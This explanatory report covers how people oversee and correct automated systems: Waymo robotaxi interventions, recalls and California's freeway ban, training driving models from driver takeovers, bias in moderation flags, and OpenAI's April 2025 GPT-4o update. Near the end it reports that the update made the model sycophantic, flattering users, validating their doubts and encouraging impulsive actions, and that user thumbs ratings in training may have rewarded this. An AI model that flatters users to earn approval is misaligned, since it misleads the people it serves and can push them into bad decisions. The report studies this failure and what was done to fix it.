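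A court can divide the blame between the driver and the company. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash involving Autopilot, and in February 2026 a federal judge upheld the verdict of about $243 million, according to Digital Trends. Such costs give a manufacturer a financial reason to improve its attention checks, even when the driver bears most of the responsibility. The verdict applies to one crash with much older software, and another jury could divide the responsibility differently.

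## Stopping or directing a car that has no driver

A Level 4 car has no supervising driver to brake when the software makes a mistake. Passengers, company staff and the police can still intervene, but none of them has both a driver's view of the road and immediate control of the brakes. Their options depend on which controls the company has built and what the law requires of it.

Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo was providing more than 450,000 paid trips a week in January 2026, according to its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) that contains its Passenger Safety Plan. California requires such a plan from any company that carries paying passengers without a driver, and the plan must explain how riders can reach the company during a trip and get a timely answer,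 according to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The commission approved Waymo's plan in August 2026. The plan describes procedures but includes little data on how well they work.

### What a passenger can do

A rider who wants to get out early presses a "Pull over" button on the in-car screen or in Waymo's phone app. The car announces that it is looking for a safe spot. The software chooses one based on free kerb space, nearby traffic and a detailed map that includes the type of road. It also takes into account parking laws and how much the stopped car would hold up other people. The rider can cancel the request.

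The button is between a flag and an override. Nobody at Waymo has to approve the request, but the software determines when and where the car stops.

Riders are not allowed to use a brake pedal. Waymo's cars have a steering wheel, but the company tells riders not to touch it or any other driving control. A rider may be reading, drunk or too young to drive, and one who looks up in alarm may not know what is behind the car.

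An immediate stop can also be more dangerous than whatever alarmed the rider. Suppose a car stops in a freeway lane, and a driver approaching at 65 mph first sees it 80 metres ahead, when the vehicle in front of him changes lanes. If he takes two seconds to react, he travels 58 metres before braking. Even if he then brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, he hits the stopped car at about 50 mph. Stopping on railway tracks would also be dangerous, and Waymo designs its cars to avoid it.

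But waiting for a safe spot is a poor solution when the software has misunderstood the road. In May 2026, a Waymo drove Elliot Slade and his fiancée through a construction zone while police chased it. Slade, who could see the signs, lights and police, said the car sped up and he thought they were going to die, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The car eventually left the highway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood.

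A rider in that position can see the fault but has no good way to communicate it. The "Pull over" button signals only that he wants to get out, and the same software that failed to recognise the closure still chooses where to stop.

The rider can also contact Rider Support, Waymo's customer service team, through the screen or the app. Waymo says agents typically answer calls and chats within 60 seconds. A car at 65 mph travels 1.7 km in 60 seconds, and the agent still has to work out what is wrong. That response time is fast enough for a lost phone or a confusing drop-off point, but too slow for a car heading towards road workers. In some threatening situations, the screen also lets riders mark a request for help as urgent or sound the horn. Riders can call 911, the US emergency number, from the app.

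Each contact with Rider Support creates a case record, which Waymo sorts by type of problem to look for trends. A complaint can therefore have a later effect even if the agent could do nothing during the trip.

### Riders who do not respond

At Level 4, unlike Level 3, the car can keep driving while the person inside sleeps, but it is hard to tell whether the rider is asleep or ill. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man in Los Angeles who fell asleep while riding home late at night from a birthday party and woke to firefighters opening the door and asking if he was OK.

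Waymo can look into the cabin through cameras and speak to riders through the car's speakers. Agents can call 911 if they see what looks like a medical emergency or someone reports one.

Waymo can do harm by calling 911 too early or too late for a rider who doesn't respond. Suppose one unresponsive rider in 500 is seriously ill. If Waymo called 911 immediately for all of them, it would send crews to 499 sleeping people for every patient. If it spent ten minutes trying to wake each rider first, it would avoid most of those calls, but someone who had stopped breathing would probably die. Playing loud messages over the speakers for a minute would wake many of the sleepers and delay help for anyone who was ill by only that minute.

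### Advice from a distance

Waymo's cars can also request help from remote assistance staff when the software cannot interpret a scene. Staff look at the camera feeds and might suggest a route around an obstruction or a turn in several stages. Futurism quotes the company's head of operations, who wrote that staff "provide advice which the system can decide to use or reject". According to Waymo, staff help within seconds, and for most requests in everyday driving the car can carry on by itself.

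Letting the software reject advice protects passengers when a remote worker misreads a camera image or does not notice a cyclist who has just arrived. It also means remote staff cannot override the car as a driver can.

One exception is Waymo's Event Response Team, which handles collisions and contact with the police. Its members can move a car remotely, for example from a freeway lane onto the shoulder, but only at very low speed and over a very short distance. One reason for caution about remote driving is the delay in the video and control signals. During a half-second delay, a car travels 15 metres at 65 mph but less than a metre at 3 mph.

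The more serious limitation is that the software normally has to request help. If it mistakes a closed lane for an open one, nothing triggers a request, and nobody may be watching. A driver supervising a Level 2 system can see the road without waiting for a request. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) adds that remote help is not always enough when conditions change suddenly on fast roads.

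### How many staff a fleet needs

In February 2026, Waymo disclosed the size of its remote staff, which its chief safety officer had declined to give at a congressional hearing. About 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half were in the Philippines, which led Senator Ed Markey to question the security of having people overseas influence American vehicles. Waymo did not disclose how often its cars ask for help.

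That frequency determines whether 70 agents are enough. If each request takes 30 seconds and each car makes one an hour, 3,000 cars generate 90,000 seconds, or 25 hours, of work every hour, so 25 agents are busy on average. The table also gives the results for the 4,488 cars that Waymo had by November 2026.

| Requests per car per hour | Agents busy with 3,000 cars | Agents busy with 4,488 cars |
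|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 37 |
| 2 | 50 | 75 |
| 3 | 75 | 112 |

With 3,000 cars, 70 agents could handle two requests per car per hour but not three. If no agents had been added as the fleet grew, they could no longer have handled two. These figures overstate the work because they assume that every car is on the road. But the 70 agents included the Event Response Team, so fewer than 70 were free for ordinary requests.

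An average also doesn't show the busiest moments, when many cars have the same problem at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars shut down and the company had to take them off the road. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* attributes this to software that could not handle traffic lights being out.

Remote assistance could make such an event worse. Suppose 1,000 cars are in an area with no power, and each drives for two minutes before it reaches a dark traffic light and asks for help. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can release 140 cars a minute. Since each car then drives for two minutes before stopping again, only about 280 are moving at any time. The other 720 are standing at junctions, where they block traffic and perhaps fire engines.

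Doubling the number of agents would reduce the number of stopped cars to 440. The company could get the same reduction by letting the software cross half of the dark junctions without input from an agent. This costs less, but the company would have to be confident that the software can do so safely. The company could also stop accepting new trips and take cars off the road before the queue builds up.

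San Diego's transit agency cited the San Francisco power cut when it objected to Waymo's expansion into San Diego. It feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolley tracks. CPUC staff rejected the protest because another state agency, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), decides whether driverless cars can operate safely on public roads. In May 2026, however, the staff asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions. The company described its incident teams, operational measures and how it would communicate with riders.

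### What police and firefighters can order

Police officers and firefighters may need to direct a car when its software has not sent a request for help and its company does not yet know there is a problem. California adopted new rules for this on 28 April 2026, as part of an update that a California State Assembly background paper (2026) calls the most significant since the state first permitted driverless testing and deployment in 2018.

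California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes three of the main provisions:

- Companies must respond to calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds.
- Emergency officials can send a company an electronic geofencing request, which marks out an area on a map. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area.
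- Police can cite the company for its cars' traffic violations.

Cars inside the area must leave, and no others may enter until the incident is over, according to the DMV announcement in Sierra Daily News. The DMV can restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars violate the order. The rules also set new standards for remote staff.

A geofence is powerful because one message applies to a whole fleet. It suits a burning building or a gas leak, where officials know which streets to close and the danger lasts for hours. It is less useful in the first moments of an emergency. A car at 25 mph covers 1.3 km in two minutes, so it could drive into the area before it gets the instruction. Cars stuck in traffic may also be unable to leave.

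Officers at the scene can also reach Waymo's hotline through a QR code on each car's window, and the Event Response Team can speak to them through the car's speakers. The team can authorise police to switch the car to manual mode and drive it away. Requiring authorisation makes it harder for a thief to take the car, but it delays officers when a car is blocking an ambulance. Waymo says it has trained more than 11,500 of California's first responders to deal with its vehicles.

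All of these methods take longer than a hand signal, the usual way for an officer to direct a driver. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo stopped correctly for an officer directing traffic at a junction, but passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car set off without permission and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The software had recognised the order to stop but did not keep applying it while the officer was out of sight. Waymo began sending out a fix in mid-September and finished on 6 November. It found no other collision linked to the fault, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

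The software also has to decide whose signals to obey. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what happens if the person waving a car through a red light is not a police officer. If the software obeys everyone, a prankster can direct the car into danger. If it requires proof of authority, it may ignore an officer in plain clothes or a road worker with a flag. Human drivers face the same choice, but they can ask the person directly.

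### Construction zones and the June 2026 recall

Waymo has had its most serious trouble following human instructions at closed freeway lanes, where people give instructions through cones and signs and may not be there when a car arrives. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs marking a ramp as closed and into a planned construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved its cars' ability to recognise and respond to closures.

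On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, it could detect the cones and still drive between them because it treated something in its own lane as the greater danger.

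Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June its safety board decided to recall all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. The recall was a software update that improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations so that remote staff could do more if a car entered a construction zone.

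Slowing the car is useful even if the software's detection is uncertain. If staff take 10 seconds to respond to a request, a car travels 290 metres in that time at 65 mph and 89 metres at 20 mph. The lower speed also gives a worker more time to get out of the way.

Every car capable of driverless operation had the update by 29 June. According to the recall report, Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. Freeway service came back later, and Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported its return on 29 July.

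### The rolling roadblock and the freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymos entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass a rolling roadblock on Interstate 280. In a rolling roadblock, or traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all lanes so that nobody can overtake. This opens a gap in the traffic ahead, where crews can clear debris or deal with a crash.

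A widely shared video shows a Waymo speeding past stopped traffic and trying to get around patrol cars. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the California Highway Patrol said that several officers had to block its path with their cars, and that they had no communication with Waymo about the incident.

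The new rules would have been little help to these officers. The roadblock moved along the freeway, so an order to avoid a fixed area would not have suited it well. An officer weaving across several lanes can hardly make a phone call, and a car at 65 mph travels 870 metres in the 30 seconds the company has to answer. The officers could stop the car only by putting their own vehicles in its way.

The April rules gave the DMV the power to restrict part of a company's operations. On 11 November, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV said the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective action Waymo had taken after May. Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets the same day, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides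 on freeways after ban in California*). Rides on ordinary streets continued.

Waymo described the episodes as largely isolated and said that the incidents on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries. It also claims that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. That figure does not resolve the DMV's objection. In January 2026, the company's published comparison with human drivers covered only surface streets, so it provided little evidence about freeways. A low average crash rate could also hide a rare failure that is especially dangerous to people working on foot beside fast traffic. But the ban pushes trips onto surface streets, where crashes also happen, and nobody has published an estimate of the net effect on safety.

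### The November 2026 recalls

Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for the hand-signal fault. Each covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

The first recall concerns 11 cases in which cars entered closed freeway lanes. Eight happened between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo changed where its cars could operate so that they would encounter fewer closures, but three more cars drove into lanes marked off with cones on 9 November. Waymo added further limits over the next two days. Such limits work only if the company knows where the closures are, and road crews can move cones within minutes.

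The June recall report describes 13 entries over 38 days in April and May, and the November recall covers 11 over 40 days. These similar totals don't show whether the June update worked, because they don't account for how far the cars drove on freeways. The fleet had grown by 16%, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the earlier period. If freeway mileage had tripled, for example, the rate per mile would have fallen by about 70%. The DMV did not need to know whether the rate had fallen to conclude that the remaining risk was too high.

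In late November, Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways while it worked on a permanent fix for closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

California's ban has no end date. Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. It is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can brake as soon as they see a cone the software has missed.

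## Training software on flags and takeovers

When a test driver brakes for a cone that the software missed, the car's log can contain both the mistake and the driver's correction. A confirmed flag similarly pairs a post with a moderator's verdict. These records can serve as training data, because a model learns from examples that pair an input with the right answer. But drivers sometimes brake late or take over for no good reason, and users leave many harmful posts unreported. Software trained to copy this feedback will learn the same faults.

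### Copying a driver

The simplest way to train a driving model is behavioural cloning, in which engineers record a good driver and adjust the model until it does what she did in the same situation. The recordings cover only the situations a good driver gets into. If the model drifts towards the kerb, it has few examples of how to drive from there, so it is likely to make another mistake and end up in a situation even less like those in the recordings.

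Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that a model that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets can make an average of up to T²ε mistakes over T steps, instead of Tε, because its errors can compound. At ten decisions a second, a ten-second manoeuvre has 100 steps. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the model would make an average of 0.1 mistakes if errors didn't affect later decisions, and up to 10 if they compounded.

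Their remedy, an algorithm called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), has three steps:

1. An expert drives, and the model learns to copy her.
2. The model drives, sometimes sharing control with the expert, who indicates what she would do in each situation it reaches.
3. The trainers add her answers to all the earlier data, retrain the model and return to step 2.

The training data therefore includes examples of how to recover from the model's own mistakes. Ross and colleagues proved that the total harm from these mistakes then grows only in proportion to T, if the expert could quickly recover from any one of them. Without such a condition, DAgger does no better than plain copying in the worst case, according to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020). A car can easily recover from a 20-centimetre drift, but perhaps not from turning onto the wrong side of a motorway.

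The second step is awkward in a real car. A person who turns a wheel that does not control the car cannot feel the result, and if control keeps switching between her and the software, the steering seems to lag. In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the person decides when to take over and keeps control until she hands it back. After an initial round of cloning, the model learns only from her driving during these takeovers.

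Kelly and colleagues tested a model trained on human takeovers in a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. It had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger model had one collision and left the road once, and the behavioral cloning model had one collision and left the road six times. Those two models each drove only about a kilometre, and Kelly and colleagues treat the result as a reason for further tests.

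Takeovers also helped the researchers estimate when the model was unreliable. The model consisted of several neural networks, and they recorded how much the networks disagreed whenever the person stepped in. They used the later takeovers to set a threshold for disagreement. In simulation, the collision rate was 12 times higher when the car started in a situation above the threshold than in one below it.

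HG-DAgger depends on a person noticing danger quickly and reacting at once, which many of the supervising drivers in crash investigations did not do.

### Using takeovers from ordinary driving

An owner who takes over during an ordinary drive is not trying to teach the car anything. She may brake too late or take over from software that was driving well. *DRARL* (2025), which uses disengagements of real robotaxis, therefore first looks for a fault in the software's driving decisions. If it finds none, it classes the disengagement as "casual" and makes no change. If it finds one, it trains the software in simulated situations with the same kind of fault.

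Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, try to correct the takeovers themselves. Their data come from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, supervised by drivers or safety testers. Each takeover triggered a recording of the 30 seconds before it and the 30 seconds after. Removing faulty recordings left 11,162 segments. Navigation problems accounted for 35.8% of the takeovers, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%.

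The software plans six seconds ahead and revises its plan ten times a second. To retrain it, the researchers need the path it should have planned at each moment. The recorded path is a poor target just before a takeover. Two seconds before the driver steps in, the next six seconds of the recording contain two seconds of the software's mistake and four seconds of the driver's correction. A model trained to copy this path learns to make the mistake before correcting it.

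Ren and colleagues build a list of alternative paths for each moment. They move the driver's correction earlier by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds, and drop any version whose starting speed or direction differs too much from the car's. They also add the 32 paths the software considered and three random variations of each. If the driver took over needlessly, the software's plan may be the best on the list.

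A second model, the scorer, ranks these paths. It learns by minimising this loss:

loss = −λ log pₙ + log(1 + e^(s* − s̃))

The first term depends on pₙ, the probability of the candidate closest to the path the car took. This probability is e raised to the candidate's score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all the candidates. The term is small when that candidate scores well above the others, so the scorer learns to give higher scores to paths like those in ordinary driving and after takeovers. The weight λ is normally 1 but falls to 0.1 in the six seconds before a takeover, when the recorded path is suspect.

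The second term applies only in those six seconds. s* is the score of the recorded path, and s̃ is an average of the alternatives' scores, weighted towards the highest ones. The term is large when the recorded path scores above the alternatives, so training pushes the recorded path's score down. The term does not specify which alternative is right, because nobody drove any of them, so the scorer has to infer that from what it learned elsewhere about good driving.

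The researchers then replace the recorded path with the highest-scoring candidate, but only in the six seconds before a takeover and only if its score is more than 0.1 higher. Finally, they retrain the parts of the driving model that plan and choose the car's path. They do not install the scorer in the car.

### A driver who brakes late

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and a stopped van is 47 metres ahead. The software fails to slow the car. After two seconds, the driver takes over, brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared, and stops 2 metres from the van. The scores in the table are invented, but the distances are calculated from the speeds.

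| Path | Braking starts | Strength of braking (m/s²) | Gap to the van after stopping | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | After 2 s | 7.5 | 2 m | 1.2 |
| Correction moved 0.5 s earlier | After 1.5 s | 7.5 | 9.5 m | 1.5 |
| Correction moved 1 s earlier | After 1 s | 7.5 | 17 m | 1.9 |
| Correction moved 2 s earlier | At once | 7.5 | 32 m | 0.2 |
| A plan the software rejected | At once | 2.8 | 7 m | 2.4 |

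If the recorded path had scored 3.0 early in training and the other scores were as shown, the second term of the loss would be 1.49. At a score of 1.2, that term is 0.45, so training has moved in the right direction. The gentle plan beats the recorded path by 1.2, well over the required 0.1, so it becomes the new target.

Moving a correction earlier doesn't make the braking any gentler. If the same braking started at once, the car would stop 32 metres short of the van and alarm whoever was behind, so the software's own plans are useful alternatives.

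A correction can also be moved too early. If a pedestrian stepped out only one second before the driver braked, moving the braking two seconds earlier would train the car to brake for someone who was not yet in the road. The scorer rates each path using what the sensors had detected by the time the path starts, so it may reject this one, but the method does not guarantee that it will.

### Results in reconstructed scenes

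To test the retrained model, Ren and colleagues rebuilt 596 difficult scenes from takeovers kept out of the training data. Their simulator generates the camera images and laser scans that the car would receive wherever it drives. A run counts as a success if it passes automated checks, including that the model's output is valid and that the car does not hit vehicles, people, obstacles or kerbs.

The table compares the original model with one trained to copy the recorded paths and another trained on the scorer's choices. The counts are calculated from the percentages the researchers report for 587 valid scenes.

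| Type of scene | Scenes | Original model passed | Direct imitation passed | Scorer's targets passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 213 | 208 | 227 |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 35 | 45 | 47 |
| Passing an obstacle with traffic oncoming | 49 | 20 | 19 | 25 |
| Junction | 189 | 128 | 140 | 146 |
| Left turn across traffic | 47 | 20 | 30 | 34 |
| All | 587 | 416 (70.87%) | 442 (75.30%) | 479 (81.60%) |

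Direct imitation helped overall, so even uncorrected takeovers contain useful information. But it made the model slightly worse when another vehicle cut in, where a late response is especially dangerous. The model also handled one fewer scene with an obstacle, which could easily be chance.

Other comparisons also support not trusting the driver's path automatically. When the researchers trained the scorer to treat the recorded path as better than the software's plan, the success rate was only 76.31%. They also tried replacing the target throughout automated driving whenever any candidate scored higher. This changed more than twice as many targets and reduced the success rate from 81.39% to 79.36%. Training the driving model directly to get high scores gave a success rate of 77.34%, perhaps because the model began to plan paths unlike those the scorer had learned to judge.

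The scorer makes sizeable errors. On ordinary driving by experts, the path it chose was on average 1.56 metres from the expert's over six seconds, although the list contained one only 0.33 metres away. Moving corrections earlier also helps oddly unevenly, with a success rate of 75.25% for one shifted version, 75.93% for three and 81.48% for five. The researchers report only one figure per setting, so some of the jump at five may be due to chance variation in training.

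### What the simulation cannot settle

The other traffic in these scenes follows its recorded path whatever the car does. If the retrained car stops earlier than the original did, a recorded vehicle may run into it from behind, although a real driver would have braked. If the retrained car pulls into a gap, no recorded vehicle will speed up to close it, although a real driver might. These errors could make the simulated success rate too low or too high.

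All the test scenes also came from takeovers, so they provide little evidence about the uneventful driving that makes up most of a car's mileage. Suppose a car meets one such difficult scene every 1,000 km. Raising success from 70.87% to 81.60% would then prevent one failure about every 9,300 km. If retraining also caused one new error of the same severity every 5,000 km on easy roads, the car would fail more often overall, but the test would not detect it.

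Over a third of the takeovers were about navigation, but the checks Ren and colleagues describe are mainly about collisions. A car that safely misses its exit might pass these checks, but its owner would still take over. Only driving on real roads can establish whether the new software needs fewer takeovers or has fewer crashes.

A takeover log also leaves out every mistake that nobody corrected. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that drivers end most conflicts before they become dangerous, so recordings contain few examples of what happens when nobody steps in. The project trains a simulator on both routine and dangerous outcomes and tests its choices on staged pedestrian crossings.

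### When a program plays the driver

Researchers outside car companies rarely have real takeover logs, so some use a program in place of the human driver. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses PDM-Lite, which drives by fixed rules inside a simulator. PDM-Lite needs no cameras because the simulator gives it the exact position of everything on the road. It takes over from the driving model for two seconds when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs from the model's by more than a set amount.

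Liu and colleagues first train the model to copy the program's corrections, as in DAgger. Copying raises the probability of the right action but does little to reduce that of a wrong one that the model is still likely to choose. They then use preference learning, in which each example pairs the program's action, treated as the better one, with the model's own, and training makes the better action more probable relative to the other.

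After four rounds, the model completed 40.83% of 220 test routes on time and without violations, up from 25.35%. In a separate comparison of the training stages, copying alone achieved 29.82%, preferences alone 33.18% and both together 34.88%. Gains levelled off after the fourth round. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model's inability to recognise whether a traffic light was red or green, which more corrections could not fix.

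*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) extends each correction forward in time so that the software learns more from it. The method predicts where the software would have taken the car over the next few steps and marks the human's action as preferable at those points too. This reduces the number of takeovers needed, as long as the same action would still be right a few steps later. Ren and colleagues instead move corrections back in time, because their drivers tended to act too late.

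Newer work uses takeovers to train vision-language driving models, which describe their next action in words before taking it. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses PDM-Lite as the expert. There is no correct action to copy for the second before each takeover, so the paper trains the model on a correct sentence instead. For example, it replaces "Decelerate to stay behind" a vehicle with an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. The model then practises in reconstructed scenes, where it is penalised for collisions and for straying from the expert's path.

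After three rounds, the success rate on the same 220 routes rose from 64.84% to 73.73%. The average time to collision, a measure of safety margin, rose from 7.23 to 8.08 seconds. In tests after one round, including the sentences about the second before the takeover raised this average from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds, so training on what happened before the correction as well as on the correction seems to help.

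Gao and colleagues also varied the share of training examples that came from takeovers. The model drove best when the share was 20% and worst when it was 100%. Training only on emergencies presumably makes a model worse at ordinary driving, so a manufacturer has to keep including recordings in which nothing went wrong.

Gao and colleagues chose a program, PDM-Lite, to make the corrections because it behaves consistently and can produce many of them. It can also avoid the late and needless takeovers that make human logs hard to use. Good results with PDM-Lite therefore show that a model can learn from reliable corrections, but not how much it can learn from a tired or nervous owner.

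For *CoReVLA*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2025) collected takeovers from human drivers. They let their model drive in a simulator until it got stuck or crashed, then replayed the scene in a virtual-reality headset to a safety driver, who took over when it became hazardous. After preference training on these takeovers, the model completed 50% of routes on the same benchmark. However, these drivers expected something to go wrong, as participants in other simulator studies did.

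### Flags as labels

On a content platform, a flagged post becomes a training example, either of a violation or of a permitted post, once a moderator has reviewed it. A permitted post that somebody mistook for a violation is useful because the software could easily make the same mistake.

A classifier learns from these examples to give each post a probability *p* of breaking the rules. A common penalty during training is −log *p* for a post labelled as a violation and −log(1 − *p*) for one labelled harmless. If the classifier gives a correctly labelled threat a probability of 90%, the penalty is 0.1. If it gives the threat 1%, the penalty is 4.6. Training therefore corrects the classifier most strongly when it confidently disagrees with the label, even if the label is wrong.

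Flagged posts are unusual, so the classifier also needs examples of ordinary ones. The easiest source is unflagged posts, all labelled as harmless, but some of these are violations that nobody reported.

Suppose a site has 200,000 posts a month, including 1,000 threats against group A and 1,000 against group B. Users flag 60% of the threats against A and 20% of those against B. The gap may exist because partisans report attacks on their own side more readily, or because B's members have given up reporting. Moderators confirm all 800 flags, and the platform labels everything else harmless, including the other 1,200 threats.

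The classifier may be able to tell from a threat's wording which group it targets, but not whether anyone flagged it. The best it can do with these labels is to give threats against A a 60% probability of being flagged and threats against B a 20% probability. If the platform sends every post above 50% to a moderator, the software will find all the threats against A and none of those against B, even though users were only three times as likely to flag threats against A.

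Retraining can then increase the bias. In the next month, the software finds 1,000 threats against A, while users again flag 200 against B. If the platform retrains the software on these results, the training data will contain five confirmed threats against A for every one against B, up from three. The platform may not notice the bias, because moderators confirm everything they receive and the total number of threats found has risen from 800 to 1,200.

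Real classifiers are less extreme because threats against different groups share many words, so some of what a classifier learns about one group applies to others. The problem is worst for abuse with its own vocabulary, such as a coded insult that only its targets recognise.

### Reviewing a random sample

The site can fix this by having moderators label a random sample of all posts, without telling them which ones users flagged. If the site draws 10,000 of its 200,000 posts, the sample will contain about 50 threats against each group. Threats against either group are equally likely to get the right label, provided the moderators recognise them. At 30 seconds a post, the review takes about 83 hours.

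The platform can train on the sample, but it contains only 100 threats. The platform can also use the sample to correct the much larger set of flags. If users had flagged 30 of the 50 threats against A and 10 of the 50 against B, the platform can estimate that they flag 60% of threats against A and 20% of threats against B. It then counts each confirmed flag about A as 1/0.6, or 1.67 examples, and each one about B as 1/0.2, or five. The 600 flags about A then represent 1,000 threats, as do the 200 about B. The platform must also take its harmless examples from the sample instead of treating unflagged posts as harmless, or it will count the missed threats twice, once as threats and once as harmless posts.

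This correction is imprecise because the sample contains only 50 threats against B. The true flagging rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%, which puts the right weight between about three and ten. The correction also assumes that the threats people flag resemble the ones they don't. If nobody flags a certain coded insult, weighting can't make up for its absence, and the platform will find it only in the random sample.

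Finding rare violations through random review requires a large sample. A sample of 10,000 posts would usually contain no example of a violation that occurs once in 100,000 posts. A platform can review more of the posts that its classifier rates as suspicious and give each a smaller weight to compensate. It still needs to review some posts chosen purely at random to find violations that the classifier misses.

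Platforms that estimate prevalence, as Meta does, already review random samples. They should keep the posts they use for measurement separate from those they use for training, or the classifier will seem more accurate than it is. Car companies could similarly review random stretches of automated driving in which nobody took over, to find the mistakes that drivers missed.

### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update

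Random samples help when users fail to report a fault that they or a moderator would recognise, but they help less when users like the fault. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, then withdrew it because it was sycophantic. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

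ChatGPT users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies, reward signals score them, and training makes replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The April update added users' thumbs ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI had found these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

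The weight of each signal can change which reply scores higher, even when the replies and the opinions of them stay the same. Suppose a frank reply gets 0.8 from the main reward signal and 0.6 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank reply wins by 0.76 to 0.66. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering one wins by 0.75 to 0.70.

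OpenAI's explanation is similar. It believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because people can prefer agreeable replies. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two reports, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user can tell at once whether a reply pleased her, but she may learn only weeks later that it encouraged a bad decision.

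The ratings were one of several possible causes. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not report testing a version without the ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the damage the ratings caused.

OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. The results of its standard tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their responses with those of other users, and people seemed to like the new version. But that test also relied partly on thumbs ratings, and if a model learns to earn a thumbs-up by flattering people, the flattery will look like an improvement when thumbs-ups are counted.

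Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company relied on the favourable figures instead and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. It monitored early use and other signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback therefore probably helped both cause the fault and reveal it.

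OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. Long-term satisfaction is harder to measure than a thumbs-up, because the company has to wait for later outcomes and work out whether the reply caused them.

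## Checking whether reported faults were fixed

When an operator changes its software because of users' reports, the easiest check is to see whether the reports fall. But their number depends on people's willingness to report as well as on the number of faults:

reports = faults × share of faults that people report

Suppose a manufacturer's cars brake for no reason 1,000 times a month and owners report 40% of these events. After the manufacturer sends out an update, reports fall by 75%, from 400 a month to 100. There are at least three possible explanations for the drop.

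| | Faults a month | Share reported | Reports a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| The update removed three-quarters of the faults | 250 | 40% | 100 |
| The update removed half of the faults, and owners became half as willing to report | 500 | 20% | 100 |
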